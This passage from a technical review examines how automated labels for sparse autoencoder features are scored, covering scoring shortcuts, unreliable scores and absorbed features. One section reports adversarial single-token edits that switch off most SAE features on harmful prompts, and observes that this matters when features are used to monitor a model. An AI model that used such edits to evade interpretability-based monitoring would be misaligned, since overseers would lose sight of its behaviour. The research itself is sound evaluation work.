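Paulo and Belrose also compared two people's scores on 40 features. The two people's scores correlated with each other at 0.87, and Claude's scores correlated with theirs at 0.86 and 0.69. Each feature had only three to five sets of passages, so one lucky guess could raise a person's score by 20 to 33 percentage points. These figures suggest, but don't establish, that Claude does about as well as a second person would. The human raters had also designed the test, and people who know nothing about SAEs might find fewer intruders.

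### Strong and weak activations as intruders

In another version of the test, all five passages activate the feature, but the intruder comes from a different decile of activation strength. If a feature only indicates whether one thing is present, its strong and weak activations should look alike and the intruder should be hard to find. When four passages came from the strongest decile and the intruder from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time. When the four came from a weak decile, the model essentially never beat chance, and it found strongly activating intruders only about 13% of the time.

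Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the features can't be both all-or-nothing and limited to a single meaning. If activation strength measured only the intensity of one concept, a strong passage among weak ones should be as easy to spot as a weak passage among strong ones. But the weak passages may be so varied that one of them looks more out of place than the strong one.

### Comparing passages with an embedding model

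Intruder detection needs a fairly capable language model for every feature. Paulo and Belrose's cheaper alternative, example embedding, works like embedding scoring but compares passages with each other instead of with a label. It compares one activating passage q with N other activating passages e⁺ and N non-activating ones e⁻:

Δ = (1/N) × ( Σ cos(q, e⁺) − Σ cos(q, e⁻) )

Here cos is cosine similarity. The same calculation is repeated for a non-activating passage, with the two groups swapped, and the results are summarised as an AUROC. The score is high when passages that activate the feature resemble each other more than they resemble other text.

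The table shows the Pearson correlations between several methods' scores and the human intruder scores. The language model's figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.83, which is a rank correlation.

| Method | Correlation with human intruder scores |
|---|---|
| Example embedding, after fine-tuning | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | 0.77 |
| Intruder detection by a language model | 0.75 |
| Detection | 0.48 |
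| Example embedding, before fine-tuning | 0.42 |

Fuzzing requires a label, but its scores track the human scores as closely as those from a language model doing the human task. This somewhat weakens the case that using labels reduces agreement with human raters, at least for these features, although detection also uses a label and tracks the human scores much less closely.

The strong result for example embedding depends on training. Paulo and Belrose fine-tuned the embedding model on about 300 features from another network, all of which had scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. Fine-tuning raised the method's correlation with fuzzing from 0.50 to 0.87. The fine-tuned model scores features without using labels, but it learned which passages belong together from features that had done well on label-based tests, so it is not an independent check on those tests.

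### When the judges see the same evidence

If a model agrees with human raters about as well as they agree with each other, researchers can reasonably use it instead of people to answer the same question about similar features with the same kind of evidence. Agreement doesn't mean the answers are right, because judges who see the same passages can make the same mistake.

In the invented example of the school-grades feature, a person and a model would both read the top twenty passages and call the feature clear. Over many such features, their kappa could be 1 even though each label missed most of its feature's firings. Adding more raters would not reveal this problem, because it comes from the choice of passages.

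Validating one score against people also doesn't validate the others. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted simulation scoring to SAEs trained on image models. A captioning model describes each patch of an image, and a language model predicts the feature's activations from the captions. They validated this score in a user study, then found that the established interpretability metrics for image SAEs did not correlate with it or with one another. Two uncorrelated metrics can't both track human judgement closely.

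Checking whether viewers agreed would not have exposed the problem with saliency maps either, because two people could both see a bird in the Guided Backpropagation map of a network with randomised weights.

Intruder detection is less likely to mislead than a rating of how good something looks, because the researchers know which passage is the intruder. But it tests only whether the feature fires in a pattern that people can recognise. The single-token features from Bricken and colleagues' shuffled network would probably pass easily, and people and models would probably agree fully, because the intruder would be the only passage where that token wasn't marked.

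## How test items and pipeline settings change the score

Software usually selects and crops the passages for a label test and, for fuzzing, marks some of the tokens. Two 2026 papers examine how much these choices affect the score. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen looked for ways to pass the tests without using the label. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Sinie van der Ben, Neele Roch and colleagues repeated four kinds of test under different settings and measured how much the scores changed.

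### Passing a fuzzing test without the label

Neuronpedia stores the results of many fuzzing tests, in which a scorer decides whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label. Chen studied 1,001 of these tests for 500 random features from an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B did nearly all the scoring. A typical test has 20 passages that activate the feature and five that don't.

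Neuronpedia crops each activating passage to 17 tokens around the feature's peak, the token where it fires most strongly, so the peak is the ninth and central token in 91.3% of these passages. The software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum, and these marks nearly always include the central token. A non-activating passage has no peak, so the software chooses which tokens to mark with a random number generator. It restarts the generator from the same seed each time, so the marks fall in the same places in all of a feature's non-activating passages, and almost never on the central token.

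A rule that ignores the label and predicts yes whenever the ninth token is marked has a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that are given the label.

Counting the marks works almost as well. In each non-activating passage, the software marks as many tokens as the feature fires on in the average activating passage, rounded up. In activating passages it leaves weaker firings unmarked, so they average 1.9 marks, compared with 3.6 in non-activating passages. Answering yes unless a passage has the number of marks used for non-activating passages scores 0.969.

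Chen also gives a formula for how well any rule of this kind can do. Let P₊(m) be the share of activating passages with m marks and P₋(m) the share of non-activating ones. The best rule that uses only the count has a balanced accuracy of

½ × (1 + TV), where TV = ½ Σₘ |P₊(m) − P₋(m)|

If 90% of activating passages have two marks, 10% have four, and all non-activating passages have four, then TV is 0.9 and the best rule based on the count scores 0.95. If the two groups have the same distribution of marks, TV is zero and the count can't help tell them apart. The same holds for the positions of the marks. A fair test could therefore mark each non-activating passage the same way as a randomly chosen activating one, though Chen has not yet built such a test.

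Other software has similar problems. Neuronpedia's newer tests for Gemma 2 2B use longer passages in which the peak can fall anywhere, and there the centre rule does little better than guessing. But the count rule scores 0.981 and the language models 0.794, on a small sample of 27 tests. EleutherAI's current software, delphi, always marks the same position in non-activating passages, about three quarters of the way through. Only 4.3% of activating passages have a mark there, so a rule that checks this position scores 0.978. Delphi also uses the same seed to draw the passages for writing a label and for testing it, so the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test passages for each feature. Detection avoids the problem with marks because its passages are unmarked.

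### Shortcuts in simulation scores

Cropping passages around the peak would also inflate simulation scores. Suppose a feature fires with equal strength on the centre token of 20 passages and nowhere else, and the test adds five passages where it does not fire. A rule that predicts 1 on every centre token and 0 elsewhere, without using the label, is wrong on five of the 425 tokens, and its correlation with the true activations is 0.89. On Neuronpedia's real passages, the rule's average correlation is 0.732, because features also fire on neighbouring tokens and their strength varies. A simulation score of 0.7 on these passages would therefore be weak evidence about the label's quality.

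OpenAI's 2023 simulation data has a different shortcut, because it lists each neuron's five top passages before the random ones. Chen took 400 neurons and predicted 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 for the rest. The average correlation was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations. GPT-4 never saw the order of the passages, so it can't have used this shortcut. But the result shows how much of the score can come from distinguishing top passages from random ones, without identifying any particular token.

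A simulation score can be split to separate these two abilities:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here η² is the share of the variance in the true activations that comes from differences between passage averages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. The correlation between passage averages is r_b, and the correlation after subtracting each passage's average is r_w. In the earlier example, where the simulator could only tell a top passage from a random one, the first term is zero and the whole correlation of 0.98 comes from the second.

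### Did the scorers use the shortcuts?

Neuronpedia's stored tests do not record which tokens the software marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code and infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the seed is wrong, the marks in non-activating passages are in the wrong positions. When those positions are chosen at random instead, the centre rule's score falls to 0.880, and the rule beats the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 tests. The count rule's result is more reliable because it does not depend on where the marks are.

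The language models showed little sign of relying on the centre mark. The scorers are not given any account of how the software built the passages, so they have no obvious reason to treat the ninth token as special. For 50 of the features, Chen found 16 passages per scorer in which the centre mark pointed to the wrong answer. Each of the three scorers accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating passages that lacked a centre mark and rejected all five non-activating passages that had one. Sixteen passages are too few to rule out some use of the cue. Scorers did somewhat better on features where the count rule did well, with rank correlations of about 0.3. They may have used the number of marks, or features that fire sharply may be easier to judge.

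Scorers trained on such passages are more likely to learn the shortcut. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens activate a feature, using Neuronpedia's cropped passages for 360 features. It scored 0.526 on 100 new features. The same model trained with blank labels scored 0.438, or 83% as high. On ordinary text, the version trained with labels scored only 0.193.

### Shuffled labels and ordinary text

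To test whether labels help once the position shortcut is gone, Chen cut new 64-token passages from OpenWebText. For each of 49 features, about five passages had the feature firing at a random position, and another five were random text. Predicting the centre token now gave a correlation of 0.003, and even the best single position, picked after seeing the answers, gave 0.015.

The activations recomputed for this test depended heavily on whether the input began with a special marker. GPT-2 small behaves abnormally on the first token of its input, and researchers usually put the marker there to absorb the effect. On Neuronpedia's own passages, the median correlation between recomputed and stored activations was 0.98 with the marker and 0.08 without it.

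The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that TypeSafe announced in September 2026. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, Jev answers typed questions, such as requests for a rating on a rubric, with structured values and probabilities instead of free text. Chen declares no affiliation with TypeSafe or funding from it. TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's architecture or training data, so it helps that Chen ran the same test on Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights are public.

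Both models simulated each feature twice, once from its own label and once from a shuffled label, which belongs to another feature.

| Scorer | True label | Shuffled label |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |

Jev did better with the true label for 46 of the 49 features, and Llama did for 41. The passages and the scorer are the same in both columns, so the difference must come from the labels. Most of Jev's score (0.285 of 0.331) came from picking out tokens within passages. The labels therefore carry information about where features fire, although a high score on Neuronpedia's cropped passages does not prove it.

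Some scorers fail this control. Two open models of the same general type as Jev scored 0.00 and 0.01 with true labels on OpenAI's neurons, about the same as with shuffled labels. Their low scores don't measure the quality of the labels, because the models apparently could not use the labels.

A shuffled label is also a weak baseline, because it comes from another feature and usually describes something unrelated. Even a vague or overly broad label should do better. Unlike the randomisation tests for saliency maps, shuffling labels leaves the network unchanged, so it can't show whether a firing pattern comes from anything the model learned.

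Jev's average score for the 49 features was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages and 0.331 on ordinary text. The two sets of passages also differ in length and in their mix of activating and random text, so cropping may explain only part of the gap. The order of the features was fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two sets of scores. This result did not meet the criterion Chen had set in advance for concluding that cropping distorts rankings. The test was weak, though, because on artificial rankings the criterion reliably detected distortion only when cropping had at least 70% of the weight in the score. We therefore know that the test passages affect the level of a score, but not how much they affect which features score highest.

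### Repeating a test with one setting changed

Van der Ben and colleagues addressed the question of ranking more directly. They scored features from SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, using simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Gemini Flash was always the scorer. They changed one thing at a time:

- the corpus, using the Pile (the collection the SAEs were trained on), web pages from C4, Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub
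- the random draw, with five samples of ten passages from the 100 that activate the feature most strongly
- the explainer, Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording of the label, with three paraphrases of the original

To measure how well the scores held up, they used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

The between-feature variance measures how much features differ from one another, and the within-feature variance measures how much one feature's score changes with the setting. If the standard deviation is 0.1 both between features and across settings for each feature, the ICC is 0.5. If the standard deviation across settings rises to 0.3, the ICC falls to 0.1, and most of the apparent difference between two features is noise. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.75 good. The estimated ICC can fall slightly below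 zero when scores for the same feature differ more than scores for different features.

The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

| Setting changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
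| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Detection was the steadiest score overall, but even its reliability was poor when the corpus or the draw changed. Fuzzing had the highest ICC of the four scores under random draws, but its ICC was below 0.5 in every row, including the one where only the wording of the label changed. Its average score was only about 0.51 to 0.57 throughout the study, where guessing gives 0.5. If the scorer barely beats chance, most differences between features will be luck. Paulo and colleagues got medians above 0.7, so the unreliability may partly come from this version of the test.

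Simulation scores can be unstable even when the label barely changes. For one Pythia feature, all five draws produced nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

### Why the draws differ so much

Some of the instability under random draws may come from the study's setup. Across 239 Pythia features, the average simulation scores for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. Independent random draws should give nearly equal averages over so many features. The averages for Apertus, a different model with a different SAE, follow almost the same pattern (0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13). Each draw therefore probably had something in common across features. For example, a shared random seed could have selected passages with the same ranks for every feature. The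 type of ICC used for draws treats these differences between draws as noise, which would lower the simulation figures.

The simulation prompt may be another cause. Van der Ben and colleagues say the score is calculated token by token, but in their appendix they prompt the model for one number per text. If the correlations are calculated over a few passages instead of hundreds of tokens, they will vary a lot by chance.

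Neither point makes single scores from small tests trustworthy, and changes in the rankings are harder to dismiss, because a shift that raises or lowers all features equally leaves their order unchanged. To compare rankings, the researchers took the ten highest-scoring features under each of two settings and divided the number on both lists by the number on at least one. They then divided the result by its expected value for random lists to get the lift, which is 1 at chance. Under different draws, the lift for simulation was 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus, so the top-ten lists typically shared fewer than one feature. Detection (2.1 and 1.0) and purity (1.7 and 2.2) were not much better. Fuzzing had lifts of 6.2 and 4.5, or about two shared features out of ten. Someone who picks the ten highest-scoring features to study would therefore get an almost entirely different set from another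 draw.

### Settings against SAE design

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE designs with the other settings fixed. They then estimated how much of the variance in scores comes from each source. Their model adds a random effect for each source to an overall average, and each source's share is its variance divided by the total. The table gives these shares as percentages, again with Pythia first.

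| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The four settings together have a larger share than SAE design on every score for both models. The paper's main text gives somewhat different percentages, such as 59% instead of 50% for draws in Pythia's simulation scores, but the overall pattern is the same. Since the five shares add up to about 100%, they appear to leave out ordinary differences between features.

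The comparison is probably not quite even, because features from different SAEs can't be matched one to one, so a change of design can only affect the average score. The other shares seem to also include changes in individual features' scores. In averages alone, design matters about as much as corpus. Pythia's mean simulation scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 across designs and from 0.57 to 0.71 across corpora. The variance split is therefore better evidence that individual scores are unreliable than that SAE designs hardly differ.

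### Domain dependence or noise

A feature's score can differ between corpora because of what the feature responds to. A feature that scores well on code and badly on Wikipedia may simply be a code feature. The label can also change with the corpus. One Pythia feature got labels about infections and diseases on general text and about computer viruses on GitHub code, though its simulation scores stayed fairly high on all four corpora, between 0.69 and 0.88. Such a feature may respond to a broad idea of a virus, with each corpus showing only part of it.

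Van der Ben and colleagues argue that this can't explain everything, because ICC was poor even between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. But the Pile is more mixed than C4, so some real difference is possible there too. The random draws give a cleaner comparison because they all come from one corpus, so differences between them can't be due to subject matter. Changing the corpus also changes the sample of passages, yet the ICC for detection was only slightly lower across corpora than across draws on Pythia (0.15 against 0.18), and it was higher on Apertus (0.41 against 0.07). These results therefore provide little evidence of domain dependence beyond the noise that any new sample brings.

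Larger tests should reduce that noise. Under a standard formula for independent measurements, averaging detection scores from ten draws would raise an ICC of 0.18 to about 0.68 and one of 0.07 to about 0.43. Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 activating passages instead of ten, so their scores were probably more reliable than these.

### Reliable scores can still be invalid

A score is reliable if repeating the test gives a similar result, and valid if it measures what people take it to measure. Van der Ben and colleagues studied only reliability. Chen's centre rule illustrates the difference because it does not use the label. Rewording the label would not change its score, so its ICC for wording would be perfect. High stability under paraphrase is therefore good evidence about a score only if shuffling the label also lowers the score.

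Low reliability limits validity, because a score's correlation with any other measure can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability, except by chance. A detection score with an ICC of 0.18 could have a correlation of at most about 0.42 with human judgement or any other measure of a feature's interpretability.

Some evidence suggests that detection scores track a property outside the test. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports higher detection scores for stable features, which reappear when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random start. Perfect scores were about 4.5 times as common among stable features as among unstable ones. But unstable features more often had labels about letter patterns, prefixes and punctuation, while stable ones more often had labels about how words function in context. Language models may be worse at applying labels about spelling,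 which could explain part of the gap.

### What to report with a score

Both papers recommend publishing a check on the test alongside the score. Chen's check is the best score a rule can get on the same passages without reading the label. A label's score counts as evidence only if it beats the rule's score and drops to that level or below when the label is shuffled. Chen also recommends cropping passages at random positions, giving non-activating passages the same pattern of marks as activating ones, and reporting the within-passage part of simulation scores separately.

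Van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to report the corpus, how many activating passages they used and how they chose them, the number of random draws, and the explainer's name and version. They also ask for at least one measure of stability, preferably from repeating the test on new draws. They suggest minimum standards of 0.5 for the ICC and 2 for the top-ten lift. The lift standard is very lenient, because with 250 features, two top-ten lists could meet it while sharing less than one feature on average.

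## Testing a label on newly written and altered text

Tests built from stored passages can easily miss text that fits a label but doesn't activate the feature. A feature labelled "harmful requests" might fire on only half of all harmful requests, even if all of its top activating examples are harmful requests. To look for such text, researchers have a language model write new passages that fit the label, then check whether the feature fires on them.

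### Writing text to fit a label

The basic test has four steps.

1. A language model, the writer, reads the label and writes several passages that fit it.
2. The researchers collect control passages, usually random natural text.
3. They run both sets through the model under study and record the feature's activations.
4. They calculate how well the activations separate the two sets.

*Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (2023) introduced an early version of this method, called SASC, for any component that takes in text and returns a number. The researchers tried it on 54 components whose correct explanations they already knew. SASC recovered the right explanation 88% of the time, compared with 75% for a baseline that summarised short word sequences. When they added noise to the components, the figures fell to 68% and 46%. Explanations with higher scores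 were more often correct, which is some evidence that the score works, at least for components with a simple explanation.

*CoSy* (2024) applied the same idea to image models. It uses an image generator to make pictures of what the label describes, then compares a neuron's activations on these pictures with its activations on natural photographs. According to *LINE* (2026), the photographs come from standard collections such as ImageNet, and one of CoSy's two scores is the AUC. PRISM's AUC score is a version of this test for language models.

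### FADE's four measures

FADE, the framework from which purity scoring comes, combines written text with natural text. Puri and colleagues define four measures:

- Clarity compares a feature's activations on texts written from the label with its activations on random natural text.
- Responsiveness compares natural passages that clearly express the concept, in a language model's judgement, with natural passages that don't.
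- Purity uses the same natural passages and asks whether the strongest activations fall on text that fits the label.
- Faithfulness is the largest increase in concept-related output that the researchers can cause by changing the feature's activation, as a fraction of the largest increase possible. It is the only one of the four that concerns what the model does with the feature.

Clarity and Responsiveness use the same formula:

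|2 × AUROC − 1|

Suppose a feature fires on a share s of the written texts and on none of the controls. It wins every comparison that involves a text on which it fires and ties the rest. If ties count half, the AUROC is s + ½(1 − s), and the formula gives exactly s. For a rare feature, Clarity is therefore close to sensitivity, the share of fitting texts on which the feature fires. (The published formula counts only wins, which would give a feature that never fires a perfect score of |2 × 0 − 1| = 1. The low scores that Puri and colleagues report suggest that their software treats ties differently.)

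One of their examples is a feature that fires on the expression "under someone's belt" but is labeled "belt". Texts written from this label don't activate the feature, presumably because they are about the kind of belt people wear, so Clarity is low. Responsiveness and Purity are high, probably because the natural passages with strong activations contain the word and few of the others mention belts. A test using only natural passages would have missed the problem.

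The table shows average scores for features from a smaller and a larger SAE, with labels from two sources.

| Labels | Features in the SAE | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Puri and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

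Clarity falls most in the larger SAE. Puri and colleagues suggest that a larger dictionary divides concepts more finely, which makes each one harder to describe. SAE features also had lower Clarity than the model's own neurons (0.57 against 0.67), although they scored higher on the other two measures. The Clarity comparison somewhat favors neurons, because a neuron scores for being even slightly more active on fitting text, while a feature that stays silent scores nothing.

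### Features that miss text like their own examples

Low Clarity can mean that the label is vague, or that the feature fails to activate on much of the text that resembles its own examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tried to isolate the second problem by leaving out the label. They collected 15 short passages that activate a feature, including the ten that activate it most strongly, and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity score is the share of the new passages that activate it. In early trials they also put an automated label in the prompt, but this made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, they think because some of the labels were too general.

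They sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. They dropped features that fired too rarely and features that stopped firing when the examples were cut to ten tokens on either side of the activating token. Most of the remaining 2,061 had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages written for them, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth.

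If all 1,347 features fired on 85% of similar text, about 13 would score 0.5 or lower by chance, so most of the 82 that scored this low probably have gaps. Tian and colleagues say many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, though these 82 are only 6% of the total. Interpretability scores are little help in identifying them, since their correlation with sensitivity scores was just 0.24. The study excluded four fifths of the sampled features, so the rate in the full dictionary could be quite different.

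A feature might have failed to activate because GPT-4.1-mini wrote passages that didn't fit the concept. To check, human raters compared 62 of these failed passages with the feature's real examples, without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the failed passages as indistinguishable from the examples and only one as unrelated. Of 24 passages that did activate the feature, they rated 83% as indistinguishable. Some features may still respond to a narrower pattern that neither the raters nor GPT-4.1-mini noticed. Such a feature would respond to part of its concept, but any label that a person would write from the examples would be too broad.

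Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Smaller tests on seven SAE designs showed the same trend. The filters removed 79% of features from the larger dictionaries and 51% from the smaller ones, so the comparison covers a smaller share of the larger dictionaries. But the drop in sensitivity agrees with the fall in Clarity and with a similar result for image models. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) altered attributes of images and found that features in larger dictionaries can match the changes less well.

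### How one feature takes a word from another

Feature absorption may be part of the reason. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found it while studying how SAEs represent the first letter of a word, in *A is for Absorption*. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B has a feature that seems to mean "starts with S". It fires on most tokens that start with S, and has an F1 score of 0.81 as a detector of them, but it does not fire on "short". Another feature does, and it also fires on "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

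The sparsity penalty encourages the SAE to keep its "starts with S" feature silent on the word "short". Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "is the word 'short'" with perpendicular directions s and w, each of length 1, so that its activations at "short" are s + w. An SAE with one feature for each direction has to fire both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the "short" feature instead has the direction (s + w)/√2, it can fire alone at strength √2. The reconstruction is just as good, and the penalty drops to about 1.41λ. The "starts with S" feature then needs only a negative weight on w to stay silent.

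Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy setting with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, it merged the two in this way.

The gap is in the dictionary, since the model still represents the first letter of "short". The researchers showed this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the first letter from the model's activations. The "short" feature points about a fifth as much in the probe's S direction as the main S feature does, but it fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Removing the "short" feature affected the model's ability to name the right letter far more than removing any other feature did. After the researchers took out its S component, removing the rest of the feature no longer had a significant effect.

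They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not get rid of it. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature looks like a similar case, since it does not fire on the prefix "al-", where another feature does.

Newly written text may not expose such a gap. If "short" makes up one in 100 uses of words starting with S, passages containing 20 of those words have only an 18% chance of including it. Chanin and colleagues could find the missing word because anyone can check the first letter of every token in a vocabulary, but nobody has a complete list of the text that a label like "deceptive behaviour" should cover.

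### Features that seem to track reasoning

To find features for broad concepts, researchers often look for ones that fire more on one kind of text than another. Several studies had identified "reasoning features" by comparing step-by-step solutions with other text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such features respond to reasoning or only to the wording that tends to come with it.

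They took 1,000 reasoning passages and 1,000 passages of general web text, each up to 64 tokens long, and recorded each feature's highest activation in every passage. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d:

d = (average on reasoning text − average on other text) / pooled standard deviation

In each of 14 main settings (combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset), the top 100 features were kept. Their average d was between 0.68 and 1.04, a medium to large difference.

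The choice of dataset strongly affected which features made the list. For the same Gemma 3 model and layer, the top 100 features from a set of mathematics problems and the top 100 from a set of general questions had only 11 to 32 in common. More features should have appeared on both lists if they tracked reasoning in general.

For each candidate, the researchers then inserted its most activating tokens into ordinary text, usually three tokens or one or two short phrases. They tried eight ways of doing this and kept the one with the largest effect. Depending on the setting, 45% to 90% of the candidates became more active by at least 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect that does not show that a feature only detects words. Between 23% and 66% showed a large effect of at least 0.8. In two older Gemma 2 models, that share was never above 8%.

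The remaining candidates did not respond much to inserted tokens, so Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to look for other counterexamples. It read a feature's tokens and strongest examples, proposed what the feature detects, and wrote two kinds of text:

- passages without reasoning that activate the feature to more than half of its maximum on reasoning text
- paraphrases of its top reasoning examples that keep the meaning but bring its activation below 5% of that maximum

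Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five attempts at each kind per round. None of the 248 features the researchers tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and neither did any of 117 features from three other models. One candidate feature fires on a passage that begins "Initially, I need to" and works through a subtraction problem about stickers. It also fires on text that uses words like "first" and "thoroughly" to describe stocking a break room with coffee, but not on a plain restatement of the sticker problem.

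The counterexamples are good evidence that these features depend on style. They are weaker evidence that the features have nothing to do with reasoning, because some of the texts don't clearly fit the category Gemini gave them. One passage classified as non-reasoning plans how to critique a novel step by step. One paraphrase of a reasoning passage keeps the topic but seems to leave out the reasoning, since it just lists uses of machine learning in healthcare. Gemini also made the final classification, and Ma and colleagues report no positive control, such as a feature whose well-tested label survives the same procedure. With up to 50 attempts at each kind of text, a capable writer might find counterexamples for almost any feature.

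They also offer a mathematical reason to expect features that track cues. Suppose the model's activations on reasoning text are a·v + b·g, where v is a fixed direction for a recurring cue such as "wait", and g is everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, spread randomly over n other directions. If the SAE has a feature for every direction, the L1 penalty shrinks each entry by λ/2 and sets entries smaller than that to zero. With a = b = 1, λ = 0.4 and n = 100, the cue survives at strength 0.8. The other entries have a typical size of 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.2, and the SAE keeps at most about 5% of their combined squared size. This explains how an SAE could keep the cue and lose the rest, but it assumes from the start that reasoning has no compact direction of its own.

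In a small check, the researchers steered Gemma 3 12B with its top three candidate features, adding each at twice its maximum activation. None improved the model's accuracy on either of two sets of hard questions. On GPQA, a science test, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The paper's abstract calls the changes minimal, which does not fit the first two figures. The steering may simply have been too strong, and without a random direction for comparison, the drops are little evidence about reasoning.

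### Changing one word

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, made much smaller changes. They replaced or added a single token in a short prompt, choosing it to disturb the SAE's features as much as possible. On a set of harmful instructions given to Gemma 2 9B, only about 20% to 30% of the most active features stayed the same on average. When they targeted active features individually, they could switch off about 90% of them. They also switched off several features with clear labels on Neuronpedia.

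When a feature stops activating after such a change, the label might be too broad, the dictionary might have dropped something the model still represents, or the model's own representation might have changed. To test the last possibility, Li and colleagues trained linear probes for one broad concept per dataset, such as whether a prompt is harmful. After the changes, the probes missed the concept at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before. The model therefore still represented the concept, which makes the dictionary a more likely cause.

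But the probes check only one property of each prompt. Changing one token in a prompt of 10 to 20 tokens can alter many details without making the prompt harmless, and some features should respond to those details. For example, a feature for the word "big" should stop activating when someone replaces "big" with "large". This would count against the feature only if its label were broader, such as "large size".

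Li and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini replace one word at a time with an ordinary synonym. Between 66% and 73% of the most active features stayed the same, and none of the individual features they tracked switched on or off. They had picked those features for having the highest or lowest activations, so most of the change probably comes from weakly active features. The synonym result is more relevant to judging labels than the deliberate attacks are, because ordinary text is full of synonyms and rarely contains tokens chosen to mislead an SAE. The attacks matter more if someone uses the features to monitor a model and a user wants to evade the monitoring.

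### Is written text a fair test?

Text from a language model differs from natural text in ways unrelated to the label. Puri and colleagues note that many earlier tests used only 5 to 20 samples, often with rigid sentence structures. Their Clarity score compares model-written texts with natural ones, so a feature that responds to tidy, machine-written prose could score well regardless of its label. They avoided model-written controls because a model asked to leave out a concept may write about it anyway.

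Texts written for other labels are a better control for style. In the PRISM study, labels taken from other neurons scored barely above chance on average, so the style of the written texts made little difference. The result could be different for SAE features.

Tian and colleagues checked whether their writer had copied its examples. A written passage and a real example shared a run of at least five tokens in 3.1% of pairs, slightly less often than two real examples (3.7%). But the written passages were somewhat repetitive. Among them, 28% of pairs shared at least two tokens in a row, compared with 18% among real examples, so ten written passages provide a little less evidence than ten independent ones.

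The writer can also misread the label. When it takes "belt" to mean clothing, the test is arguably right to fail the label, because a person would probably read it the same way. Failing the label is less fair when the writer is not capable enough to do the task. GPT-4.1-nano, a smaller model than the one Tian and colleagues used, struggled with it.

The writer's habits can raise scores as well as lower them. Given the label "popular tourist attractions", a model will probably write about the Eiffel Tower and other obvious cases, where the feature is most likely to fire, and leave out borderline ones. Natural text contains more borderline cases, but a sample may still include very few passages that fit the label without making the feature fire. This is probably why Responsiveness was high for "belt".

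## Comparing scores with random models and random dictionaries

A label for one of the single-word features in Bricken and colleagues' shuffled network would pass most of the tests described so far. To find out how much of a typical score comes from training, Heap and colleagues replaced the weights of language models with random numbers, and Korznikov and colleagues fixed parts of the SAE itself at random values.

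### Five versions of each model

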